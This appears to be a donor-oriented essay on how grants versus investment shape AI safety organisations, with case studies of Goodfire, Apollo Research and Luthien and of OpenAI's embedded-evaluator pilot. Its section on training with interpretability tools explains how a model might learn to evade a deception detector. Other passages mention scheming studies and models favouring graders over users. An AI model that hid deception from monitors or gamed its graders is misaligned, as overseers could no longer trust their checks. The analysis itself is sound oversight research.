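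Congress could expand or shrink this market, so an investor in an audit startup is partly betting on what it does. Benedetto and Lewis (2026) note in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* that the Frontier Act, a bill from July 2026, would require independent evaluation across the country. But CBS News reports in *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that no comprehensive federal framework exists and that it's unclear what Congress will do. Pritzker wants any federal law to leave the state rules in place, while a technology trade group wants a federal solution to conflicting state laws.

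In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The same month, six large technology companies signed a nonbinding White House accord that calls for external audits.

Anthropic has since given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and broad access to its systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed more limited agreements in November with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, another research organisation that evaluates models. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one researcher complains that only two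 of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. The first engagements are also short, with Apollo's lasting four months and Transluce's six weeks, according to Mowshowitz.

These pledges have created more work than revenue. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to act as an evaluator, but it has been discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says evaluators need a viable business model and asks who is paying them. The nonprofits in such pilots get most of their money from donors. An AI company's pledge can therefore make a grant more useful without making an investment more attractive.

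### When the audited company pays the auditor

An auditor that relies on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Illinois tries to limit this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. OpenAI likewise says it never makes payment depend on an assessor's findings. But a developer that chooses its own auditor can switch the next year, so a strict auditor can still lose business.

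Selling the developer something else adds to the problem. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A startup could end up in the same position by selling monitoring software to a developer whose safeguards it also assesses.

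Developers can put pressure on assessors by controlling what they publish, as well as by paying them. The sample contracts that OpenAI released in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. Apollo got better terms in November 2026. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. But Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can choose which OpenAI staff Apollo speaks to.

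Before investing in a company that does this work, a donor can ask to see its publication terms and find out how much of its income comes from its largest customer. The donor can also ask whether an AI developer owns any shares, because under the Illinois rules that developer couldn't hire the company as its auditor. A donor could instead give a grant to an evaluator that takes no money from developers, though the evaluator would still need their permission for internal access.

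## How the source of money changes what gets researched

A funder can change what an organisation studies without asking for a particular result. Founders decide whom to approach, funders choose among the plans they receive, and managers keep the projects that will help them raise more money. The same team may therefore do different work with a grant than with an investment, which is one reason to estimate b_g and b_i separately.

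### Who applies, and who gets the money

Founders who go to investors usually have a product in mind and want to build a large company. Someone who wants to spend five years on the mathematics of how agents form goals has no product to pitch to them. But a company can attract engineers who would never join a charity. BlueDot points out in an essay on safety startups that companies can offer early employees shares and the prestige of a growing business.

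Grants attract people who want to choose their own questions, and some will give up income to do so. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) cites research on job offers to new biology PhDs, which found that jobs offering scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. Grant applicants need to know what grantmakers are looking for, which favours people who are already in their circles.

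Investors also look for a large market. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, a review of the economics of venture capital, Lerner and Nanda (2020) worry that it suits only a very narrow band of new technologies. A monitoring tool that thousands of firms could buy might qualify, but a device for checking that countries are keeping to an AI treaty probably wouldn't, however important, because few governments would buy one. Lerner and Nanda are writing about venture capital in general, and a donor investing their own money can accept a smaller market. But the startup will probably need later rounds from ordinary venture funds, so its founders have to consider those funds' requirements from the start.

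Grantmakers can pay for work that has no market, but they tend to fund what they already believe in. Coefficient Giving provides over half of the grant money, so a project its staff think is misguided has far fewer funding options. Grantmakers who used to be researchers may also find a research proposal easier to judge than a plan for political advocacy.

Companies are only partly protected from this problem. BlueDot argues that they are less exposed because a startup with a good business case can replace an investor who loses interest. But Lerner and Nanda worry that a fairly small number of venture investors hold much of the money and shape what it pays for. Nearly all investors also want a return, so a project with no customers gains little from having more of them to approach.

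### What survives inside the organisation

Once a company has customers, their requests compete with its research plan. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn calls the danger "getting pulled sideways". Founders start with good intentions, but the need to make money draws them toward work that earns more and does less good. He gives three examples:

- A company sells safety evaluations to AI developers. The developers also want capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and training environments, which are practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. Both are more profitable than the safety work.
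- A company builds monitors to catch unsafe behaviour, then finds that it can earn more by using them to analyse models' capabilities.
- A company makes safety tools for AI developers, but there are too few developers to support it. It turns to ordinary businesses, with no clear reason to think the new products will help with more advanced systems.

Training environments are probably the most worrying of these products, since their purpose is to make models better at tasks. Capability evaluations are more mixed, because they can show a safety team whether a model could break into a computer network, but a developer can also use evaluation scores to guide further training.

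Even a company that sells only safety products will tend to work on failures that its customers can see. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer complains and an engineer fixes the problem. Customers don't complain about deception they haven't noticed, so the company can easily put off work on detecting it.

Hobbhahn says he worries about motivated reasoning here. For almost any decision that trades safety for profit, someone can argue that it will help safety in the long run. Selling training environments might pay for more safety research, and catching ordinary faults might teach the team how to build better monitors in general. He thinks both arguments can be true, but that it's very hard to tell when they are. If founders say that sales will pay for safety research, a donor can ask how much they will spend on it and by what date, then check a year later.

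A grantee has a similar reason to do whatever will get its grant renewed. BlueDot mentions the pressure to publish at prestigious conferences and to please grantmakers. A recent study of economists suggests that the funder may not even have to ask.

In early 2025, news organisations reported that US agencies were flagging words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis" in research grants and applications. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines 28,081 economics working papers from before and after the change. At American universities that rely heavily on federal research money, the chance that a paper used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to universities that rely on it less. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about one of those subjects, so the economists seem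 to have changed what they studied as well as their wording.

The result was similar when Rohner and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, which points to self-censorship. When they classified economists only by their own university, ignoring their co-authors, the estimate was about half the size and not statistically significant.

The effect is probably smaller in AI safety, because a government can threaten a whole university, while a philanthropic funder can usually do no worse than stop giving. But the same caution could easily affect a nonprofit that gets most of its money from one funder. Its staff might avoid criticising that funder's strategy, even in a project that someone else funds.

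### When research should move into a company

Hobbhahn compares AI safety to solar power, where scientists had to solve the basic problems before manufacturers could take over. He thinks customer feedback is now at least as useful as the usual research methods in some safety fields.

Aghion and colleagues built a model of when such a move makes sense. In their model, a product is worth nothing unless it gets through every stage of development. Academic scientists accept lower pay in return for choosing what to work on. A firm can assign its scientists the work most likely to complete the next stage, but it has to pay them extra for giving up that choice.

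In the simplest version, with one scientist at each stage, the work should move to a firm when:

p × N > z

Here p is the chance that the stage succeeds if the scientist works on it, N is the value of reaching the next stage, and z is the extra pay a scientist needs to do work they would rather not do. Early in a project N is small, because many later stages could still fail, so it makes sense to pay scientists less and let them follow their interests. Near the end N is large, so it's worth paying them z more to stay on the task.

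Scientists who wander off sometimes open up a new line of research. If O is the expected value of those new lines, the condition becomes:

p × N > z + O

Work should then stay in academia longer. A firm would ignore the new lines of research because they are too far from making money to justify its higher wages.

Moving too early can be costly. Aghion and colleagues give an example with eight stages and a final prize worth 100. Several scientists can work on a stage at once.

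| Timing | Stages in academia | Stages in a firm | Chance of success | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 5 | 7.8% | 2.08 |
| Too early | 1 | 7 | 4.4% | 0.06 |

The early move to a firm is harmful because the firm would hire only about two scientists for the second stage, giving that stage a 20% chance of success, compared with 50% in academia. The example exaggerates the gap by setting academic pay to zero, which lets universities hire without limit.

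AI safety research, too, probably needs freedom early on and direction later. But a grant doesn't always give researchers freedom. A nonprofit's director can direct them as closely as any firm, and restricting a grant to one project can limit them just as much. The model also assumes that whoever owns the finished product collects its full value. That isn't true of work that prevents a catastrophe, so a firm might abandon such work even at a late stage. The model also doesn't account for deadlines. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, some new lines of research will produce results too late, and focused work becomes more attractive, whether a company or a nonprofit does it.

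### What gets published

Companies have an obvious reason to keep useful methods secret. BlueDot accepts this but argues that hidden research is better than none. BlueDot also acknowledges that this holds only if companies bring new people and money into the field. If a founder leaves a nonprofit and takes half its researchers along, work that would have been public may become private.

Some companies share what they develop. BlueDot's best example is Volvo, which gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt. Sharing may be harder for a safety company whose evidence comes from customers. One reader of *The case for AGI safety products* hoped that monitors would find reproducible examples of AI systems misbehaving in realistic work, which researchers badly need. But those examples might contain a customer's private code.

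Grantmakers usually like publications, partly because they are easy to see. This preference keeps more of the research open but also encourages papers that nobody uses.

Economists have tried to measure how private money affects the openness of research. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, predicts that private researchers will concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. Roughly 1,300 of them had depended on one of 61 narrow federal programmes whose funding temporarily fell by at least 40%. The study compared them with the other 16,700, whose programmes had no such cut.

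After a funding cut, a researcher's chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, while publications fell by about 15%. The lost papers tended to be more basic and more cited, and the additional patents tended to be less cited. The chance of starting a high-tech company, or joining one in its first year, fell by about 80%. Patents and startups were rare to begin with, at around 0.2% per person per year, so the absolute changes in both were small.

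Babina and colleagues think a switch to private money explains much of this. In fields that already had some private funding, researchers raised 29% more of it after a cut. Companies that sponsor university research usually claim broad rights to the results, whereas federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish them or start a business. Of the patents that ended up with a private company, more than 40% belonged to the company that had funded the research.

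The study can't fully separate the effect of private money from the effect of having less money, because researchers' total funding fell by 14%. The publication data cover only biomedicine, and the fall in publications isn't statistically significant under some other ways of calculating the margin of error. The private funding category also includes some nonprofits.

For AI safety, the findings apply best to an AI developer that pays an outside group for research and owns the results. They apply less well to a donor with a SAFE, who has no rights over the company's research. The fall in new companies also suggests that a donor who wants more safety startups to invest in may get them by first giving researchers grants with few conditions.

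### Which subjects attract newcomers

People entering a field tend to go where the jobs are, and investors can create far more jobs than grantmakers can. BlueDot cites an estimate that about $190 billion of venture capital went into AI in 2025. If investors put 1% of that into safety products, that would be $1.9 billion, roughly the total of all AI safety grants expected in 2026. Students would then see many more openings in monitoring and security than in theory.

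Grants can sustain a subject that no company would hire for. A fellowship may be the only way for a young mathematician to try agent foundations. But if a handful of funders all favour the same approach, newcomers will learn that approach whether or not it's right.

Funding may do less to change what established researchers study. Babina and colleagues cite two studies in the health sciences that found researchers' direction responded relatively little to funding and market opportunities. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) similarly suggests that the terms of a grant may have little effect on how researchers pursue a new direction. In Babina's data, the fall in new companies was largest among graduate students and postdocs, who are often deciding what to do next. A donor who wants to change what people study may therefore achieve more by funding newcomers than by trying to redirect a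 senior team.

### Is revenue a reality check?

BlueDot's main defence of commercial pressure is that "revenue is a reality check". Researchers can keep a project going for years by persuading grantmakers and one another that it matters, even if nobody uses the results. Such work tends to fail without anyone noticing, whereas a company that can't sell anything runs out of money. So BlueDot thinks mission drift is often good, because the original mission may have been a bad idea.

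Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, who wrote the essay, have an interest in the answer because Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes started BlueDot's programme for founders. But their complaint about unused research is reasonable, and a donor should ask any grantee to say who has used its work.

Revenue is good evidence about problems that customers run into often, but not about rare ones. Suppose a startup sells a monitor to 100 firms, and an unprotected firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe failure each year. Even if the monitor does nothing at all, the chance that none of the firms has a severe failure in two years is:

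0.999^200 ≈ 82%

The customers would probably be satisfied and renew their contracts, and the startup would look just as successful as one whose monitor worked perfectly.

Revenue is an even worse guide to harms that fall mostly on people other than the customer. BlueDot itself calls markets "terrible at pricing safety" and accepts that businesses won't currently pay for some necessary work. Poor sales may show that a product is bad or that its founders are bad at selling, but not that the problem is unimportant.

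Nonprofits can test their work in ways other than selling it. They can count how many AI developers use their methods, or pay an outside team to try to reproduce their results. Hobbhahn praises two tools whose makers don't seek a profit: Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Docent, which helps people examine what AI agents have done. The makers of both can find out whether people want their tools without relying on sales.

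Changing direction can correct a bad plan, but that depends on why the team did it. If a startup drops a monitor because a model easily evaded it in tests, the new plan is probably better. But if the monitor works and the startup drops it because customers would rather pay for faster agents, the startup earns more without having a better plan for safety.

A donor shouldn't give much credit for a safety product that founders plan to build later, because companies don't often change course that much. A reader of Hobbhahn's post went further than the post and suggested that founders build whatever sells, even if it isn't the best product for safety, then return a year later with more money and a larger team to build a second one. Aghion and colleagues cite a study that followed 49 venture-backed firms from their first business plans until three years after they went public, and only one changed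 its core business. The study leaves out firms that never went public, and a company can add a safety product without changing its core business, so some founders might still follow through.

### Signs a donor can watch

A donor can notice many of these changes by asking for the same few facts every year, starting before they hand over any money.

The share of staff who do research is useful, but the donor should also ask for the number of researchers. If a company grows from 10 people, 8 of them researchers, to 60 people with 18 researchers, the share falls from 80% to 30% while the research team more than doubles. It's more worrying if the number falls, or if the researchers now spend most of their time on customers' requests.

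The donor can ask what the organisation decided not to publish and why. A company that has to protect a customer's data may still be able to describe how its test works. A grantee should be able to name people outside its own circle who have used its recent papers.

A startup's customer list shows where its next requests will come from. If a customer is an AI developer, the donor can ask whether the developer's safety team or the team training its next model is paying. For a grantee, the donor can ask what share of its income comes from its largest funder and whether it has ever published something that funder disagreed with.

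Dropped projects may reveal the most about how funding affects research, because organisations seldom announce them. The donor can ask for a list of them, with a reason for each. If a company drops projects only when customers won't pay for them, the need for revenue is probably diverting it from safety work. A grantee that has never dropped a project may not be checking whether its work is useful.

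## What happened at companies founded to do safety research

Goodfire and Apollo Research set out to do safety research and now have investors and paying customers. Goodfire sold shares from the start, while Apollo relied on grants for its first two and a half years. Luthien, a younger startup, also switched from a nonprofit to a company in 2026.

For each company, a donor can ask what the founders said they would research, who paid for it, what the company sells and publishes now, and what would probably have happened on grants alone. The last answer is always a guess, but comparing the company with nonprofits that do similar work makes it easier to guess well.

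### Goodfire

Goodfire works on interpretability, which means trying to link the numbers inside a model to its behaviour. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes one of the company's methods, removing a model's components one at a time. If the model gives the same answer without a component, it probably wasn't using that component.

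Goodfire first planned to sell tools for finding and fixing faults inside models. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) compared this to brain surgery and said it could reduce the need for expensive retraining. Goodfire was already a public benefit corporation and named reducing catastrophic risks as one of its aims.

It raised $7 million in that seed round, $50 million in 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, for a total of $207 million. The last round valued the company at $1.25 billion. The venture firm Lightspeed led the seed round. Another venture firm, B Capital, led the last round, and Salesforce's investment arm and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part in it.

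Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* (IT之家). Even a stake that small would probably disqualify Goodfire from auditing Anthropic in Illinois.

Goodfire now sells access to a platform for examining, changing and monitoring models, and it works closely with a few partners. One of its first customers was Prima Mente, a healthcare startup with a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA. Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, and the scientific literature had no data on whether length was useful for diagnosis. The finding could be medically valuable, and the work let Goodfire test its methods on a real problem, but it does little about severe risks from AI.

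Some of Goodfire's other work is closer to the original aim. In June 2026 it published a research post on detecting when a model realises it is being tested. Its pilot at OpenAI, where it will study models during training, also fits that aim. OpenAI is paying for the work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, and its leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke to the startup several times over the summer while OpenAI staff were trying to understand their company's security breaches. No sale followed. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers.

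Mowshowitz tells readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives from this, but that's hard because staying independent could both help more developers make their models safe and make the owners richer. A donor who invested in February would have roughly quadrupled their money in a $5 billion sale and could have given it away within a year or so. Instead, they still have shares that they may not be able to sell.

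In 2024, grants almost certainly wouldn't have paid for the same research at the same scale. Goodfire's seed round was more than four times the size of Apollo's first grant. Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how training data affects what models become, received two grants from Open Philanthropy totaling $1,557,000, less than 1% of what Goodfire has raised. Larger grants have since become possible, such as Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution, but two years earlier a new interpretability group couldn't have counted on one.

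If grants had funded Goodfire, it would probably have been a small lab that published most of its methods and never built a platform or worked on Alzheimer's. Some of its research might have happened anyway at Google DeepMind, where Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded the interpretability team. Still, investors seem to have paid for more interpretability research than donors would have. But much of the $207 million pays for a product and for science that a safety grantmaker wouldn't have chosen, so only part of it should be counted as safety funding.

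### Training a model with the tools that check it

The main dispute about Goodfire's work concerns a programme it calls intentional design. Developers usually train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score better, without knowing what has changed inside. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's announcement of its 2026 funding round, calls this approach "ham-fisted and prone to bizarre failures". Goodfire wants developers to find the parts of a model responsible for a bad behaviour and use that knowledge to guide training. Goodfire says it has used interpretability in this way to halve a language model's hallucinations, the false statements a model makes up.

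This goes further than the 2024 plan, which was mostly about understanding and editing models. It is probably also easier to sell, because developers will pay more readily for a better model than for a report on what is wrong with their current one.

The objection is that using interpretability in training may spoil it as an independent check. Interpretability might reveal that a model is hiding something behind harmless answers, even when ordinary tests don't. But if developers train the model on a detector's readings, it may learn to get past the detector.

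Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. A detector that reads the model's internal activity flags 90 of the deceptive ones. The developer then trains the model to set off the detector less often, and afterwards it flags only 9 answers. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore false alarms.) There are two possible explanations:

- The model now gives only 10 deceptive answers, and the detector still catches 90% of them.
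- The model still gives 100 deceptive answers, but its internal activity has changed so that the detector catches only 9% of them.

The developer sees 9 flags in both cases. If the detector were looking for hallucinations, the developer could check the facts to find out which explanation was right. But the most serious risks come from deception about a model's goals, and for that there may be no reliable check besides the detector.

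There is some evidence that models in training learn to please whatever is scoring them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for. The researchers weren't testing Goodfire's methods, and a score based on a model's internal activity might work differently, but the finding makes the objection harder to dismiss.

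Goodfire argues that models contain a lot of structure and that refusing to use it in training is an unnecessary handicap. It expects more precise training to produce better-aligned models, and it offers monitoring of finished models on the same platform. It didn't discuss in the announcement whether using this structure in training could undermine the monitoring.

The two may be compatible, since a developer could train with some detectors and keep others back to check the result. But this works only if the two sets pick up different signals, because a change that hides deception from one detector may hide it from others too. The training method also matters. Goodfire has published research on predicting what a model will learn from a dataset before training starts. Removing bad examples at that stage is less likely to teach the model to evade the detectors than rewarding it whenever they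 flag nothing.

The question now matters in practice because Goodfire will both monitor training runs at OpenAI and help improve the models. A donor considering an investment could ask which detectors the company never uses in training, and who outside the company tests whether those detectors still work. Without good answers, the donor should use a wide range for b_i that includes some chance of harm.

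### Apollo Research

Apollo's first grant from Open Philanthropy funded research on whether AI models are aligned, focused on interpretability and detecting deception, and some work on governance. A later grant for general support brought the total to about $3.7 million.

Apollo Research had customers long before it had investors. Apollo reported that in its first year it won a contract from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to develop tests for deception. Apollo also looked for weaknesses in an OpenAI service that lets customers adapt models for their own use.

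But grants didn't give Apollo a secure income. In a December 2024 report, Apollo Research (2024) said it was still looking for philanthropic funders who would commit recurring seven-figure sums, and that its leaders spent a lot of their time raising money. It wasn't having trouble finding staff, having hired five more full-time people in the previous six months and got its first choice each time.

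Some of Apollo's best-known research also predates its investors. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a study of scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the researchers found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models and tried an early method of reducing it.

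When Apollo became a PBC in January 2026, it said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The new company needed the intellectual property that the nonprofit side had built up. A charity generally can't transfer assets to private owners for less than they are worth, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property, and the company paid that amount, which Apollo didn't publish. The nonprofit side's remaining funds are to go to related work, such as building the field of evaluations.

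This matters to anyone who gives a grant to a project that may later become a company. Apollo's early donors funded it when it was new and risky, but their grants gave them no shares. If the company becomes very valuable, charity's gain from that early work is limited to what the nonprofit received in the sale, unless the nonprofit also has shares. Apollo says it had told foundations since 2023 that it might become a company, so they had a chance to ask for different terms.

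Apollo used the money from its oversubscribed seed round to set up a product team separate from its researchers. It also reserved two board seats for directors who can put the mission first. The company has since released its monitor, Watcher, and opened an office in San Francisco.

Apollo has also kept publishing research. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists recent work that includes a method for measuring whether a model is seeking rewards and a case for letting outsiders assess training runs. Interpretability was prominent in both early grants but is missing from the plans Apollo announced in January 2026. Investors may not have influenced that change, since Apollo was already concentrating on scheming when it depended on grants.

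The pilot with OpenAI is the largest test so far of how Apollo behaves as a company. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI to study whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use of the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

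Infobae reports that OpenAI is paying Apollo as well as Goodfire, though the amount isn't public. OpenAI limits the models, time periods and questions that Apollo can examine. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

In September, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing needs access equivalent to an employee's, but two months later it accepted considerably less. Boise State Public Radio quotes a post by Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, in which he contrasts real employee-level access with "being hired to do a specific job". Apollo's fee can't be the whole reason it accepted, because two nonprofits accepted limited access without payment.

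With grants alone, Apollo would probably still have studied scheming and might well have joined the pilot. It almost certainly wouldn't have built Watcher so quickly, and its leaders would have spent more time fundraising. It is too early to tell whether that would have been worse, because that depends on how much Watcher does for safety. It also depends on the date, since a nonprofit Apollo looking for long-term funding in late 2026 could have applied to Project Tailwind, where "scale" funding starts at more than five times what Open Philanthropy gave Apollo in those first two grants.

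### Luthien

Luthien wants to sell products for AI coding agents, and its reasons for becoming a PBC were more practical than Apollo's. It had joined Seldon Lab, a startup programme that ran from January to April 2026 and accepted only for-profits. It also said that grant cycles were too slow when companies were adopting coding agents so quickly. It was still waiting for the US tax authority to confirm that donations to it would be tax-deductible.

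Luthien's founders had assigned their intellectual property to the company when they set it up, so the company didn't have to buy it from the nonprofit as Apollo did. They contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and dealt with the existing grant money case by case.

None of these reasons is evidence that investors judge the work better than grantmakers do. A faster grant through a fiscal sponsor would have solved two of the problems Luthien described, although it wouldn't have got the founders into Seldon Lab. A donor who likes a project but wants it to remain a nonprofit may be able to help just by deciding quickly.

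### Groups that stayed on grants

Two companies and two nonprofits are working for OpenAI at about the same time in its pilot, which offers an unusual chance to compare the two kinds of organization. The table combines the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with reports from the assessors and the press.

| Assessor | Form | Payment from OpenAI | Task | What it can publish |
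|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Company | Yes | Find out whether models try to undermine controls | Two reports, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Goodfire | Company | Yes | Monitor training runs and help fix problems | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Nonprofit | No, but may accept computing credits | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
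| Transluce | Nonprofit | No, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report that leaves out results on models OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's terms aren't clearly worse than those of the two unpaid assessors, Transluce and METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls the content of its report, and it can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, much as Apollo can. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, and Mother Jones points out that this is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October.

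So refusing payment didn't get the nonprofits free access. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

Payment could still matter later. If Apollo publishes a damning report, it may lose a customer, and its investors will notice. METR and Transluce would lose access but no fees. Some organisations have strict rules to protect their independence. METR doesn't accept payment for assessing the risks of advanced AI systems. AVERI, which audits AI companies, refuses cash from the leading developers and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

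Both METR and AVERI accept free use of the developers' models. This is worth a lot of money to an organisation that runs many tests, and a developer could withdraw it. A donor who wants an evaluator to be independent could offer to pay for its computing, which might be a better use of a grant than hiring another researcher.

Nonprofits don't seem to be publishing less. In the five weeks from early October 2026, METR released reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, an article on how AI systems might cover up misbehaviour, and a study of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. For that study, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses. In September, Apollo had begun a pilot to attack a different OpenAI safeguard. Grants can evidently pay for some of the work Apollo now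 does as a company.

The organisations are harder to compare by size. The three nonprofit researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or 18 working days in total. Apollo's six people will have about 480 working days at OpenAI, assuming each works 20 days a month. But OpenAI decided how long the investigators could stay, so their short visit is weak evidence of what METR had the resources to do. METR has since placed six people at Anthropic.

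Investors seem to make the most difference when the work needs a product, a sales team or a lot of computing power, as with Goodfire's platform. For evaluations, where access to models is often scarcer than money, it's much less clear that becoming a company helps an organisation do better research.

### Few cases and short histories

Three companies are too few to show how often investment helps or harms safety research. They are also young. Goodfire announced its first funding in August 2024, and Apollo and Luthien have been PBCs for less than a year. If pressure from investors builds slowly, for example as a company misses sales targets, it may not have appeared yet.

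Successful startups are also easier to find than failed ones. Goodfire announced its funding rounds and attracted a possible buyer, but a safety startup that ran out of money in its first year may have left only an old website. The same is true of nonprofits. METR and Transluce are among the best-known evaluators, but a grant-funded group that produced nothing useful would be easy to overlook.

There is no control group either. Investors chose teams they expected to do well, so Goodfire's founders might have achieved a lot with any kind of funding. The OpenAI pilot comes closest to a fair comparison, but OpenAI picked all four assessors and gave each a different task. Much of the evidence also comes from the organisations themselves, including Goodfire's claim about hallucinations and Apollo's account of why it became a company.

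Before generalising from these cases, a donor could look at companies that have had longer to succeed or change course, such as Conjecture, Aligned AI and Elicit (which grew out of the nonprofit Ought). All three started before Goodfire. Adding Redwood Research and FAR.AI to the grant-funded group would make the comparison less dependent on evaluators. Each organisation's original research plan would be the most useful thing to collect, because founders tend to describe their early aims differently once they know what worked.

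## Judging whether the money makes a difference

Even if Goodfire would do more for safety than any other company a donor could invest in, the donor's investment might change nothing, because Goodfire could have raised the same money from someone else. So a donor has to ask separately whether the company does good, whether others would have funded it anyway, and whether another company would otherwise have done the same work.

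In *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Paul Brest and Kelly Born distinguish enterprise impact, the good a company does, from investment impact, what an investor's money adds to that good. A third term, nonmonetary impact, covers advice, introductions and other help. The company, like the investor, has to add something that would not have happened anyway. A company that ships many bed nets does little good if it only takes over customers from a government programme.

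In the formula a × b, a should account for the chance that another funder would have paid, and b for the chance that a rival would have done the work. A donor who counts the rival in both terms will subtract its effect twice.

*How Investors Can (and Can't) Create Social Value* (Brest, Gilson and Wolfson, 2018) points out that it is much harder to create social value by buying shares in companies that match one's values than it is to buy them. A portfolio of admirable companies is therefore weak evidence that the investor's money made a difference.

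### What an investor can add

The clearest way for an investor to make a difference is to accept terms that an ordinary investor would refuse. Brest and Born list taking a lower return, guaranteeing a loan, being repaid after other investors, waiting longer for a return, and giving the company more freedom in how it uses the money. They treat the return that the investor gives up as effectively a donation. They also list "perspicacity", the ability to spot a good company that other investors have missed, which is the only item that needn't reduce the investor's return.

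An investor can also go first and draw in others, which can raise the value of a above 1, as in Harris's example. Almost any early investor can claim to have done this, so a donor should ask the later investors whether the first cheque affected their decision.

A small cheque can be worth a surprising amount for its size, even if it only speeds up a round. Suppose a month of one person's work costs a startup $20,000, and its two founders each spend half their time raising money. A donor's $100,000 lets them finish two months early. That frees two person-months, worth $40,000, so a is about 0.4 even if the startup would eventually have raised the same total. If the donor had needed to put in $500,000 to get the same result, a would be only 0.08.

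A donor's money can sometimes make a difference by letting a startup's founders turn down an investor who wants them to drop their safety research. If the startup is running out of cash, they may otherwise accept that investor.

Advice and introductions count only if they depend on the investment. A donor who would introduce the founders to a bank's head of security without owning any shares shouldn't count that introduction as a benefit of investing.

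Checking a company takes a lot of work even when the investment is small, which is one reason Brest and Born give for ordinary investors passing up good companies. Miller Center's *True Cost of Impact First Investing* (2026) studied eight organisations that put impact before returns, with 362 deals and $197.2 million under management, or about $545,000 per deal. They completed more deals a year than comparable traditional funds and spent less on each one, but the report still found that their work was short of funding. A donor who already knows the field and can assess a $200,000 investment cheaply may therefore face little competition, which would make their money more likely to make a difference.

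### A cheque into a full round

Suppose a startup wants $5 million and investors offer it $7 million. If a donor invests $250,000 of the round on market terms, the startup turns away $250,000 from someone else and still has $5 million to spend, so the capital part of a is close to 0. Brest and Born make the same point about an environmental investor who pushes into a clean-technology fund that ordinary investors would have filled.

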